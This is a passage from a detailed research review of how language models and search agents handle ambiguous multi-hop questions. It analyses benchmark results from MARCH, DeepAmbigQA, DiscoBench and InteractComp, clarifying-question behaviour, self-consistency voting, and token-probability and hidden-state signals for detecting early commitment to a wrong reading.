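They estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens are key and argue that the error rate for the others approaches zero as context builds up. If the number of key decisions stops growing, reliability stops falling as the text gets longer. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all these quantities together on one benchmark, so the predicted curves rest on argument rather than fitted data.

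Each hop in a multi-hop question involves at least one key decision, such as naming the bridge entity, so adding hops adds key decisions. Under Arbuzov and colleagues' objection, a longer explanation is not in itself more likely to go wrong, but a longer chain of facts still is.

Success on longer tasks can be higher than independent errors would predict. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests sequences of dependent software requests, GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of individual steps. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-step chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of this gap comes from lenient grading, because a chain can pass even if it fails some intermediate checks.

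*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success fell faster than the formula predicts for Qwen3 30B, but more slowly for the average of the ten models it tested. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks four times as long, compared with a prediction of about 33%. The ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, compared with the 34% predicted from their short-task average.

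The paper attributes the faster decay to agents persisting in their errors. Persistence alone cannot explain it, because it affects only runs that have already gone wrong. For success to fall faster than the formula predicts, runs that are still on track must become more likely to fail as they continue, or the longer tasks must be harder from the start. The paper's data offer some support for the second explanation, since DeepSeek V3's rate of early failures rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones.

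Repetitive tasks provide better evidence of accelerating errors, since every item is about equally hard. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a sharp drop in accuracy once a task passed a certain length, typically between 10 and 300 items. It explains the drop with a model in which an error at one position makes errors elsewhere more likely.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, which makes the average success rate fall more slowly than it would if errors were independent. Suppose half of all questions never cause an error and the other half cause one 20% of the time at each hop. The average error rate at the first hop is 10%, but the success rate after four hops is 0.70, compared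 with 0.656 if every question had a 10% error rate at each hop.

These disagreements make little difference at the length of most multi-hop questions. The two-step success rate in APIFlow-Bench was 84.3%, compared with the 84.4% expected if errors were independent. A model that picks the wrong reading 20% of the time loses far more accuracy than this 0.1-point difference on a chain of any length.

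## Tests on ambiguous multi-hop questions

The benchmarks MARCH, DeepAmbigQA and DiscoBench test models on questions that are both ambiguous and multi-hop. Models miss many correct answers on all three. Early commitment is one possible cause, but a model may instead look for the right fact and fail to find it. It may also find answers for several readings and report only one because it assumes the asker wants a single answer. The benchmarks only partly separate these causes.

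| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as a full answer | Models tested include |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARCH | 2,209 | The answers to two readings | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) |
| DeepAmbigQA | 3,600, half of them ambiguous | Everything that fits any reading | GPT-5 (2025) |
| DiscoBench | 211 | The answer to the one reading the user intends | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 (2026) |

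### How researchers built the questions

To build MARCH, Park and colleagues started with 24,834 questions from MuSiQue. Four language models checked each question for semantic, syntactic and constraint ambiguity, and a label counted only if all four agreed. GPT-4.1 then wrote clarified versions of each ambiguous question, broke them into sub-questions and answered them from Wikipedia passages. Three other models checked every part of the result, and Park and colleagues kept only the items that all three approved. The final set has 734 semantic, 739 syntactic and 736 constraint questions.

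All four models initially agreed that 11,703 of the MuSiQue questions, or 47%, had constraint ambiguity, but later filters removed most of these. Five people then checked 60 of the final questions and found about 90% of them valid in every respect. The paper's main text reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92 for whether a question was ambiguous. Its appendix reports 0.59 for the same judgment, even though the raw agreement was 98%.

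Each MARCH question has exactly two reference answers, even when its wording allows more. One question asks who won the IndyCar race in the largest city of the state that contains Yuma's library district. That city is Phoenix, Arizona, but the question does not specify a year. The reference answers are Álex Palou and Hélio Castroneves, so a reply naming Mario Andretti, for the 1993 race, gets no credit. The question is also labeled syntactically ambiguous, although its grammar is clear and the ambiguity comes from the missing year.

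Ji and colleagues built DeepAmbigQA more mechanically. They collected ambiguous names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, wrote programs that look up facts in Wikidata, and ran each program once for each thing the name could refer to. GPT-5-mini turned each program into an ordinary question. One question is which genres *Americano* and *Sleepless in Seattle* have in common. The answer is drama for the 1916 film *The Americano* and romantic comedy for the 2011 film *Americano*.

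This method gives complete answer lists if Wikidata is complete. Human annotators checked 90 ambiguous questions and rated 91.2% correct. To save effort, they judged only whether each thing with the shared name led to at least one answer, and did not check the whole list.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced DiscoBench in *When Search Agents Should Ask*. They wrote clear multi-hop questions, mostly in Chinese, and then removed details that single out one candidate. One original question included a game by the studio Pathea that won the bronze prize at a particular awards event. In the ambiguous version, the game only "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. A simulated user reveals the missing detail if the agent asks about it.

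The 211 questions contain 463 ambiguities. Forty-four questions have one, 82 have two and 85 have three. However, 27% of the items counted as ambiguities are factual errors, such as an invented nickname for the Netherlands. An agent that accepts such an error has made a mistake, but it has not dropped a second reading.

DiscoBench divides each question into sub-questions, called checkpoints, which the simulated user gives one at a time. At each checkpoint the agent can search, ask the user or answer. The user confirms a right answer and gives the next sub-question, but a wrong answer ends the run. DiscoBench therefore shows how agents handle each choice, but not how a wrong reading passes from hop to hop. Tao and colleagues describe how an agent that picked *Portia* could go on to find a real publisher for the wrong game without noticing the mistake. In DiscoBench, that run would stop at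 *Portia*.

### Scores on MARCH

The main MARCH score is strict match, the share of reference answers whose text appears in the model's reply. For a second score, a separate question-answering model reads the reply and tries to extract an answer to each clarified question. This score is F1, which measures word overlap between the extracted answers and the reference answers. GPT-4.1 also rates each reply from 0 to 5.

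Park and colleagues tested three models with six methods. The table shows strict match scores. DIVA, an earlier system for ambiguous questions, rewrites the question into several readings and checks the evidence it retrieves.

| Method | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 21.0% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| Chain of thought, no search | 21.5% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| One search | 25.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
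| One search, chain of thought | 25.6% | 23.2% | 21.3% |
| DIVA | 28.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| ReAct (repeated search) | 21.0% | 21.3% | 23.2% |

Two graduate-level annotators answered a sample of 60 questions and averaged 73.0% on strict match and 62.0 on F1. They could search the whole web, while the models searched only Wikipedia, which may explain part of the gap between their scores. The project page lists the benchmark as a 2026 conference paper, but the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

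Early commitment alone cannot explain scores this low. Every question has two reference answers, so a model that always answered one reading correctly and ignored the other would score 50%. The best result in the table is 28.8%, or about 0.58 correct answers per question. That system therefore gave neither answer to at least 42% of the questions, and to more than that if it ever gave both answers to the same question. On those questions it either answered its chosen reading incorrectly, chose a reading outside the reference pair, or worded a correct answer differently from the reference.

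Wording probably accounts for some of the loss. Park and colleagues tried to shorten any reference answer of more than ten tokens, but a quarter of the final answers still have 15 or more, and a correct reply is unlikely to repeat such a long phrase exactly. The ratings from GPT-4.1 do not resolve this, because they also reflect other qualities. Among the six methods, GPT-4.1 rated Qwen3's replies highest when the model did not search, although those replies contained fewer reference answers than the replies from most of the other methods.

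The averages in the table do not consistently show that repeated search reinforces a first choice. Park and colleagues argue that ReAct follows one dominant reading and then finds more evidence for it. As a rough test, ReAct should then do worse than a single search with the original question. It scored about four points lower with Qwen3 and one point lower with Gemini, but three points higher with DeepSeek. The reinforcement may well happen in individual runs.

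Park and colleagues also break down scores by type of ambiguity, but they do not state which method produced them. The scores are probably from CLARION, their system that lists readings before it searches, because the averages are within 0.3 points of CLARION's and match no other method's. With Qwen3, the scores were 46.5% on constraint questions, 35.0% on syntactic ones and 33.9% on semantic ones. They suggest that constraint questions are easier because the readings often share a bridge entity, which lets a system recover from a poor first choice. The breakdown does not show whether the same order holds for systems that consider only one reading.

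### How much difficulty ambiguity adds

Park and colleagues ran the same methods on two other datasets to test whether the combination of ambiguity and several hops is the problem. ASQA contains ambiguous questions that mostly need one hop, and MuSiQue contains ordinary multi-hop questions. The table gives each method's average over the three models.

| Method | ASQA, strict match | MARCH, strict match | ASQA, F1 | MARCH, F1 | MuSiQue, exact match | MuSiQue, F1 |
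|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 76.0% | 22.5% | 38.5 | 26.6 | 6.2% | 51.9 |
| DIVA | 71.7% | 22.2% | 32.9 | 21.2 | 11.8% | 53.8 |
| ReAct | 82.3% | 21.8% | 40.8 | 22.7 | 13.5% | 54.3 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the methods handle ambiguity alone or multiple hops alone reasonably well, but fail when a question combines them. The ASQA results fit this conclusion, although the size of the drop depends on the measure. Strict match is 50 to 61 points lower on MARCH than on ASQA, while F1 is only 12 to 18 points lower.

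Familiarity with the facts may account for much of the difference. Without search, the three models scored between 67% and 71% on ASQA and between 16% and 21% on MARCH. They already knew most of the answers to ASQA, so the two datasets differ in how obscure their facts are as well as in the number of hops.

The MuSiQue scores weaken the conclusion further. The methods exactly matched the reference answer on only 6% to 13% of these questions, so having several hops could alone cause most of the difficulty. Exact match is harsher than strict match because the whole reply must equal the reference answer. The F1 scores are 52 to 54, but they are not on the same scale as those for MARCH, because F1 on MuSiQue compares the reply itself with one answer, while F1 on MARCH compares extracts with two.

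DeepAmbigQA uses the same measures for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The main one is recall, the share of a question's correct answers that the model gives. In November 2025, Ji and colleagues reported that GPT-5's recall was 0.71 on unambiguous questions and 0.48 on ambiguous ones. GPT-5 gave a complete and correct list of answers for 21% of the unambiguous questions and 13% of the ambiguous ones.

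The 23-point drop does not measure the effect of ambiguity alone, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. The ambiguous questions have longer answer lists (10.3 entries on average, against 8.8), which makes them harder to answer completely. But they need fewer steps (3.7 against 4.3) and involve about half as many intermediate people and things, which should make them easier. The drop due to ambiguity could therefore be larger or smaller than 23 points.

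DiscoBench comes closest to a fair comparison because Tao and colleagues also tested five models with the ambiguity removed. The table shows these June 2026 results and the share of checkpoints each model passed. For the "warned" column, the prompt included a warning that a question might fit several candidates and an instruction to ask when it did.

| Model | Checkpoints passed | Final accuracy | Final accuracy, warned | Final accuracy, ambiguity removed |
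|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 63.6% | 43.1% | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 40.8% | 53.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.0% | 39.8% | 38.9% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.6% | 35.5% | 38.9% | 74.4% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 40.4% | 16.1% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 39.0% | 16.1% | 15.2% | 42.9% |

Removing the ambiguity raised accuracy by 27 to 40 points, which is the best evidence that ambiguity itself causes many failures in multi-hop search. However, the gain combines two effects, because a restored detail both identifies the intended candidate and improves the search query. For example, an agent can search more precisely for a Pathea game that won a named bronze prize than for a game that won "an award".

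Doubao had the best final accuracy without a warning, at 43.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 27.5%, but usage-policy filters blocked it on 37 questions, so its score is not comparable. With the warning, average final accuracy across ten models rose from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Tao and colleagues treat the gap between checkpoints passed and final accuracy as a sign that unresolved ambiguity stops agents from completing the whole chain. Some gap would appear anyway, because a wrong answer ends the run. Suppose an agent passes each of four checkpoints with probability *p*:

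final accuracy = p⁴

share of checkpoints passed = (p + p² + p³ + p⁴) / 4

With *p* = 0.81, final accuracy is 43% and the share of checkpoints passed is 61%, close to Doubao's 43.1% and 63.6%. Ambiguity lowers *p*, but the gap between final accuracy and checkpoints passed needs no further explanation.

The same caution applies to results by number of ambiguities. Nearly every model was less accurate on questions with three ambiguities than on questions with one. Success rates for unrelated ambiguities multiply, so accuracy would fall even if one ambiguity did not make the next harder to resolve.

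### Dropped readings and missing evidence

DeepAmbigQA gives the best indication of how many readings a model covers, because its prompt instructs the model to list the answers to each reading separately when a question fits several. This reduces the chance that a model omits readings because it interprets the prompt as a request for only one answer. Park and colleagues' printed prompt template for ReAct-style search on MARCH calls only for a "concise, well-supported answer", so a model could follow it and still lose half the marks.

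GPT-5's precision, the share of its answers that are correct, was 0.91 on the ambiguous questions in DeepAmbigQA. Early commitment to one reading would produce high precision with low recall, but so would a superficial search of every branch.

A rough calculation suggests that GPT-5 usually covers more than one reading. If it followed only one branch per question, out of an average of 3.3, and found 71% of the answers there, as it does on unambiguous questions, its recall would be about 0.71 / 3.3 = 0.22. Its actual recall was more than twice that. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a much smaller model, the same calculation gives 0.15. Its actual recall was 0.14, which is consistent with following one reading. The estimates would be higher if the models tend to choose branches with many answers, and somewhat higher for questions with only two branches.

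The models' replies also show different ways of leaving out a reading. One question asks which actors in the film *The Island* have had an Academy Award nomination, and several films have that title. Ji and colleagues print the replies:

- Qwen2.5-7B noted that there were several films, then wrote "With no year provided, I choose the 1980 film".
- GPT-4o-mini assumed that the question meant the 2005 film and did not mention another.
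- Qwen3-4B answered about a different film, *Shutter Island*.
- GPT-5 gave separate lists for the 2005 and 1980 films.
- GPT-5-mini covered those two and also checked a Russian film from 2006, for which it found no nominated actors.

Qwen2.5-7B identified the ambiguity but still committed to one reading, while GPT-4o-mini gave no indication of it. Both replies leave out correct answers, so a recall score does not distinguish between these two behaviours.

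Ji and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Of GPT-5's failures, 71% involved missing information, meaning that correct answers never appeared in the documents it retrieved, and 12% involved reasoning errors, meaning that the answers were in the documents but GPT-5 left them out. One failure can have more than one cause.

The 71% figure includes branches that the model never tried to search, so it is not clear evidence that weak retrieval is the main problem. If GPT-5 looks up only the 2002 film *City of God*, its documents will not cover the later work of the 2011 cast, even with a perfect search tool. Separating such cases from retrieval failures would require checking whether the model wrote a query about the missing branch.

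An experiment with query expansion provides some of this information. Before searching, the model rewrites the question as several more specific ones, covering every reasonable reading it can think of, and must then answer each one. The table gives recall with and without query expansion.

| Model | Unambiguous | Unambiguous, expanded | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
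| GPT-5-mini | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

GPT-5 gained 13 points on ambiguous questions and only 3 on unambiguous ones. If expansion helped only by prompting more searches, the two gains should be closer. The difference suggests that GPT-5 had been leaving out readings it could name and research. Its precision barely changed, so the gain did not come from adding wrong answers.

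Expansion reduced the gap between the two sets of questions from 23 points to 13, so dropped readings account for a substantial part of GPT-5's difficulty but probably not all of it. The share of ambiguous questions with a complete and correct list rose only from 13% to 18%. Because the model writes the expanded questions from memory, they still omit any reading it does not know.

The smaller models gained much less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B seemed to follow one reading, yet telling it to list readings hardly helped. Perhaps it could not identify the other readings, or it identified them but could not find their answers. Ji and colleagues do not report how many readings each model listed, which would help to decide between these explanations.

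A separate step that filtered the retrieved text for relevant passages raised GPT-5's recall on ambiguous questions from 0.48 to 0.52, a third of the gain from expansion. This smaller gain fits the finding that most missing answers were never in the retrieved documents.

### Guessing, searching and asking

DiscoBench records what agents do when they reach an ambiguity. Tao and colleagues compared nine models on 146 ambiguous checkpoints that all nine had reached. They sorted the attempts by whether the agent asked the user and how many times it searched.

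| What the agent did | Average share of checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

Agents guessed more often than they asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one of the nine agents that asked at more than half of the checkpoints. Doubao asked an average of 0.84 questions per task, although each task contains about 2.2 ambiguities. This is partly because many runs ended before the agent reached the later ambiguities.

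Agents that ask the right question get a clue that identifies the answer, and agents that guess never see it, so the 37-point advantage of asking over a quick guess does not measure the benefit of noticing ambiguity. The 93.4% figure mainly shows that models use a good clue well. The agents also chose when to ask, so they may have asked more often at checkpoints where the ambiguity was obvious and easy to resolve.

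In eight of the nine models, agents that searched more than three times before guessing passed fewer checkpoints than those that guessed sooner. Tao and colleagues suggest that long searches are a sign that the agent knows about several candidates but does not ask which one the user means. Question difficulty could also explain the result, since agents search more when an answer is hard to find. The average difference is under five points, and some of the individual figures are based on fewer than 30 attempts.

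The type of ambiguity affected how often agents noticed it. They often detected factual errors more easily than names or criteria that fitted several candidates. In one question, "top three beer festivals" could refer to a world ranking that includes Munich or a Chinese ranking that includes Harbin. Both cities fit the other clues, which require a name of three Chinese characters and a latitude above 40 degrees north. A search for either city works normally, whereas a search for an invented country nickname or a misheard name returns nothing useful.

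More reasoning helped somewhat. When Tao and colleagues raised Doubao's reasoning effort from medium to high, the share of ambiguities it detected rose from 37.2% to 47.3%.

An earlier benchmark, *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of agents choosing when to ask. It has 210 ambiguous search questions and a simulated user who can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The best of 17 models, GPT-5, answered 13.73% correctly. When models received the missing details at the start, the best score was 71.50%. Allowing up to 20 rounds instead of 5 raised accuracy only from 14% to 20%, because the models hardly asked any more questions. Requiring them to ask before answering raised accuracy from 14% to 40%.

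The researchers required the models to ask, so this gain cannot come from models choosing easier questions to ask about. It shows that models can often obtain and use the missing information but do not seek it on their own. As in DiscoBench, though, the user's replies add information, so the gain does not come from awareness of ambiguity alone.

The 13.73% score greatly overstates the risk in ordinary use, where a model that assumes the common reading will be right far more often. In this test the popular reading is always wrong, because each question describes a little-known target using only features that it shares with a more popular alternative. Deng and colleagues also revised questions that at least two of three models, including GPT-5, could answer without asking. The questions focus on identifying one target and may not involve a chain of dependent hops.

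### Newer models on unclear requests

Two studies from late 2026 test newer models on related tasks. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (November 2026) gave ambiguous requests to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two smaller open models without mentioning the ambiguity. Each model could talk with a simulated user for up to ten turns. The models tended to answer in the first turn and often made wrong assumptions, but they rarely asked irrelevant or repeated questions. On questions from AmbigQA, the open models were only about half as accurate as Claude and GPT-5.4, even though the user corrected wrong assumptions. AmbigQA questions are ambiguous but not multi-hop, so the study supports the finding that models seldom ask clarifying questions but doesn't show what happens at later hops.

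The other study, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), looks at long research reports. It compares complete requests with versions that left out details. To make the omissions realistic, the team first studied 176 cases in which researchers had added information to a request after seeing an agent's first answer. The added details most often concerned scope, such as a period or place (45% of cases), followed by technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

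In October 2026, they reported results for three research agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. Leaving out details made the reports worse at meeting the user's needs, but for the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of citations that supported the reports' claims did not change significantly. A report can therefore cite its sources accurately and still answer a different question from the one the user meant, as in the *Hobbit* example.

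Wen and colleagues also traced the words in each search query to their source. With incomplete requests, agents took fewer words from the request and more from their own knowledge, which suggests that they filled the gaps with assumptions. But their searches also became broader, with queries that changed more between the start and end of a run and returned more documents the agent had not seen before. This does not fit a simple picture in which an agent chooses one reading and searches ever more narrowly within it. Incomplete requests may differ from ambiguous ones in this respect, since they do not offer a few distinct readings.

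### Separating the causes

None of the three benchmarks tests a model on each reading separately and compares the results with its answer to the original question. Such a test would show which answers a model can find when the reading is specified. MARCH includes clarified versions of its questions, and DeepAmbigQA records which people or things share each name, so researchers could run the test with existing data.

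Suppose a model gives 60% of the correct answers when it gets each reading as a separate question, but only 40% when it gets the ambiguous original. The 40 points it loses even on clear questions come from retrieval errors, missing knowledge or faulty reasoning, and the other 20 come from the ambiguity. If telling the model to cover every reading raises its score to 55%, it could find the answers for 15 of those 20 points but did not give them unprompted. It may have lost the last 5 because it did not think of a reading, or because it mixed up the readings when it handled them together.

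The trajectories would show why the model left out the 15 points. If it searched for Fender's pickups but reported only the F-Series, it kept both readings open until the final answer. If it never searched for Fender, it dropped that reading before looking for evidence, which is early commitment. A clearer instruction about the final answer would help only in the first case.

Latent ambiguity is harder to study with these benchmarks. Each ambiguous question in DeepAmbigQA contains only one ambiguous name, so no second ambiguity can depend on how the model reads the first. DiscoBench questions have up to three ambiguities, but an agent reaches the later ones only after answering the earlier checkpoints correctly. MARCH may contain questions like the Mustang one, but Park and colleagues do not report scores by the hop where the ambiguity appears.

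A direct test could use pairs of runs on the Mustang question. In one run, the model would choose the maker on its own. In the other, researchers would tell it that the asker means the guitar. If the model correctly interprets "pickup" as a guitar part in the second run but never considers that meaning in the first, its choice at the first hop kept it from detecting the later ambiguity.

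## Detecting commitment before the answer

Disagreement between repeated runs is a common warning sign of a wrong answer, but runs that share a misreading agree with one another. Other methods use token probabilities, hidden states (a model's internal activations) or reruns from intermediate steps to check whether a run has settled. These methods can help locate problems within a run, but none shows which reading the asker meant.

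### When repeated runs agree

Self-consistency takes a vote among several runs, and many systems also treat agreement among the runs as a measure of confidence. Suppose a model chooses the Ford reading of the Mustang question 95% of the time. Ten runs will all choose Ford with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, whichever Mustang the asker meant. Agreement therefore measures how consistently the model chooses a reading, not how likely the asker is to have meant it.

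Voting over several runs can make the model less likely to follow the right reading. If the asker means the guitar and the model chooses that reading in 20% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs chooses it only about 1% of the time, because voting favors the more common reading.

In multi-hop search, voting adds little even when questions are mostly unambiguous. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions. A vote among three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding whether to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-70B were right 87% or 88% of the time when all three runs agreed, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs. Gemini 3 Pro was only about one point more accurate when all three agreed.

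Consistent errors limit these gains. Mehta called a question consistent if the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of questions were consistent but had a wrong majority answer. These questions made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, so variation between runs would reveal a smaller share of Claude's errors. On hard questions, about 30% of the consistent "errors" were correct answers marked wrong because they were in a different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

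Agreement early in a run is a weaker signal of correctness than agreement on the final answer. Mehta tested whether similar actions at the second step predicted a correct majority answer. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case, in which a model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. The paper calls these errors self-consistent. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, detected Llama-3.1-8B's other errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.46. This failure follows almost directly from the definition, since answers that all mean the same thing don't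 vary in meaning.

Tan and colleagues' test of hidden states is more informative. A classifier trained on Llama's activations scored 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.79 on self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's activations raised the score on self-consistent errors to 0.87. They suggest that this works because models seldom share such errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model may help less with misreadings, because models tend to share a preference for the famous sense of a name.

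Reasoning can also make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, sampling eight answers per question. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number of those that are *a*. If three of five wrong answers are the same and the other two match each other, C is (6 + 2) / 20 = 0.4. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, thinking raised C from 0.379 to 0.509. C rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks.

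Thinking also reduced the number of questions on which most samples were wrong, so voting did not become less useful overall. The remaining errors were harder to spot through disagreement among samples. Althoubi tested weighting votes by the model's confidence in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and none was reliably better than a plain vote.

A model that gives the same answer in most samples can still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 for each question in each run. In 77% of cases on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions in these multiple-choice questions. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness in all twelve comparisons,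 with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

Disagreement is hard to interpret too. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are acceptable, so a model that alternates between them looks uncertain without being wrong. All six uncertainty measures they tested predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. An ambiguous question can therefore cause a false alarm if the model varies its reading, and its ambiguity can go undetected if the model always picks the same one.

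### Uncertainty in token probabilities

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, look for signs of failure within a single chain of thought. They use the probabilities that the model gave to candidate tokens at each position, and compute five signals:

- entropy, the spread of the distribution;
- the gap between the two highest probabilities;
- the negative logarithm of the highest probability;
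- the number of tokens needed to reach 90% of the total probability;
- the share of leading candidates whose probability is at least 90% of the highest.

When two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats and the gap between the probabilities is 0.6. At 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.06 nats and the gap rises to 0.98.

Thoria and colleagues take the average and the extreme value of each signal over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They train a simple classifier on these figures to predict whether the final answer is wrong, and score it by PR-AUC, which rewards finding failures without raising false alarms. They then compare each opening with the full text:

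Δ(T) = PR-AUC(first T tokens) − PR-AUC(full text)

In committed failure, some opening of the text predicts failure better than the full text does, and the commitment point is the length of the opening that predicts failure best. In persistent uncertainty, prediction keeps improving up to the end of the text.

Gemma4-31B showed committed failure on coding problems, where the score fell from 0.430 with the first 256 tokens to 0.374 with the full text. Llama-3.1-8B showed persistent uncertainty on mathematics problems, where the score rose from about 0.76 with the first 128 tokens to 0.82 with the full text.

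Thoria and colleagues classified 23 configurations, most of which paired one model with one dataset, covering mathematics, science and code. Fourteen showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23, but 14 of those successes follow from the definition, because they label a configuration committed only if Δ is positive at the best opening and then count a positive Δ as a correct prediction. For the nine persistent configurations, they predicted that no opening would beat the full text. Six matched this prediction, and the other three missed it by about 0.002.

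The pooled advantage of the best opening in the committed configurations was also small, at 0.013, and choosing the best of several openings tends to inflate it.

The commitment point describes a model's results on a whole dataset, so a value of 256 does not mean that any particular run settled at its 256th token. Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, locate their commitment boundary in a single chain. A commitment point of 256 also does not prove that the model generally settles there, because uncertainty in the opening may simply reflect a hard question, and the routine text that follows may dilute the average.

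Thoria and colleagues argue that these signals are especially useful for committed failures, where repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. They tested this with three models on GPQA, sampling 15 answers per question. But agreement between samples predicted failure far better than the token signals did (PR-AUC of about 0.78 versus 0.42), including for Gemma4-31B, the only one of the three models with committed failures.

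Combining the two raised the score by 0.026 for Gemma and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the two models with persistent uncertainty. The argument implies that Gemma should have gained the most, but all three gains are small enough to be chance. The signals did help save computation. If Gemma's questions are ranked by confidence from a single run, repeated sampling can be skipped for the most confident 30% without missing any of the 20 questions that its vote got wrong.

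None of these tasks involved search or deliberately ambiguous questions. If a model gives Ford a probability of 0.99, its token probabilities show almost no uncertainty when it writes the name. The signals would therefore be weakest for the readings a model prefers most strongly.

### Similarity between hidden states

Hidden states can show whether several runs have become alike before they finish. Mehta and Datta measured this in the experiment described earlier, in which Llama-3.1-70B attempted 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each step and calculated the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

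Sim = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the activations from two runs, *n* is the number of runs, and the sum covers every pair once. Ten runs give 45 pairs. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction.

Questions whose runs had similar activations at the fourth step tended to have runs of similar length. The correlation between activation similarity and variation in length was −0.35, where variation is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. Two other models showed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.65 and −0.36.

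Overlap in the text the runs had retrieved was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta accounted for this overlap, hidden states no longer predicted variation. Similar activations may mean only that the runs had read the same pages. Ten runs that search for Ford's best-selling pickup will read similar pages about the F-Series, even if the asker meant the guitar.

The correlation also varied by question type. It was −0.57 on easy questions, which were yes/no comparisons, and −0.02 on hard ones, which needed at least two retrieval steps. There was therefore almost no correlation on the questions where an early choice is most likely to affect later hops. As noted earlier, similarity also does not separate questions that are consistently answered wrong from those that are mostly answered right.

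To test the effect of commitment more directly, Mehta and Datta instructed the model at the third step to commit to a strategy, including the line "Do not change strategies or start over". In another condition, they instead added filler text of the same length, telling the model to continue as it normally would. Runs in all three conditions shared the same history up to that point.

| Text added at step 3 | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
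|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

These accuracy figures use a more lenient matching rule than the earlier counts of right and wrong questions. The instruction to commit reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler, but did not significantly change accuracy. The 15% reduction compared with the unmodified agent could be due to chance. All four questions that the unmodified agent consistently got wrong stayed wrong with the instruction.

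The filler raised the similarity between runs but, if anything, made their lengths more variable. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the shared filler, so high similarity does not necessarily mean that the model has settled on the same plan in each run.

Mehta and Datta also trained a monitor to predict from partial runs whether a question's full runs would vary. Given three runs up to the fourth step, it reached an AUROC of 0.81. They suggest using such a monitor to decide where to sample more or gather more evidence, and checking separately whether the answer is correct.

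### Rerunning an agent from each step

A researcher who knows the correct answer can measure how much each step reduces the chance of reaching it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, do this for coding agents. They define the prefix value as the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from a given point:

V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, B − t steps left)

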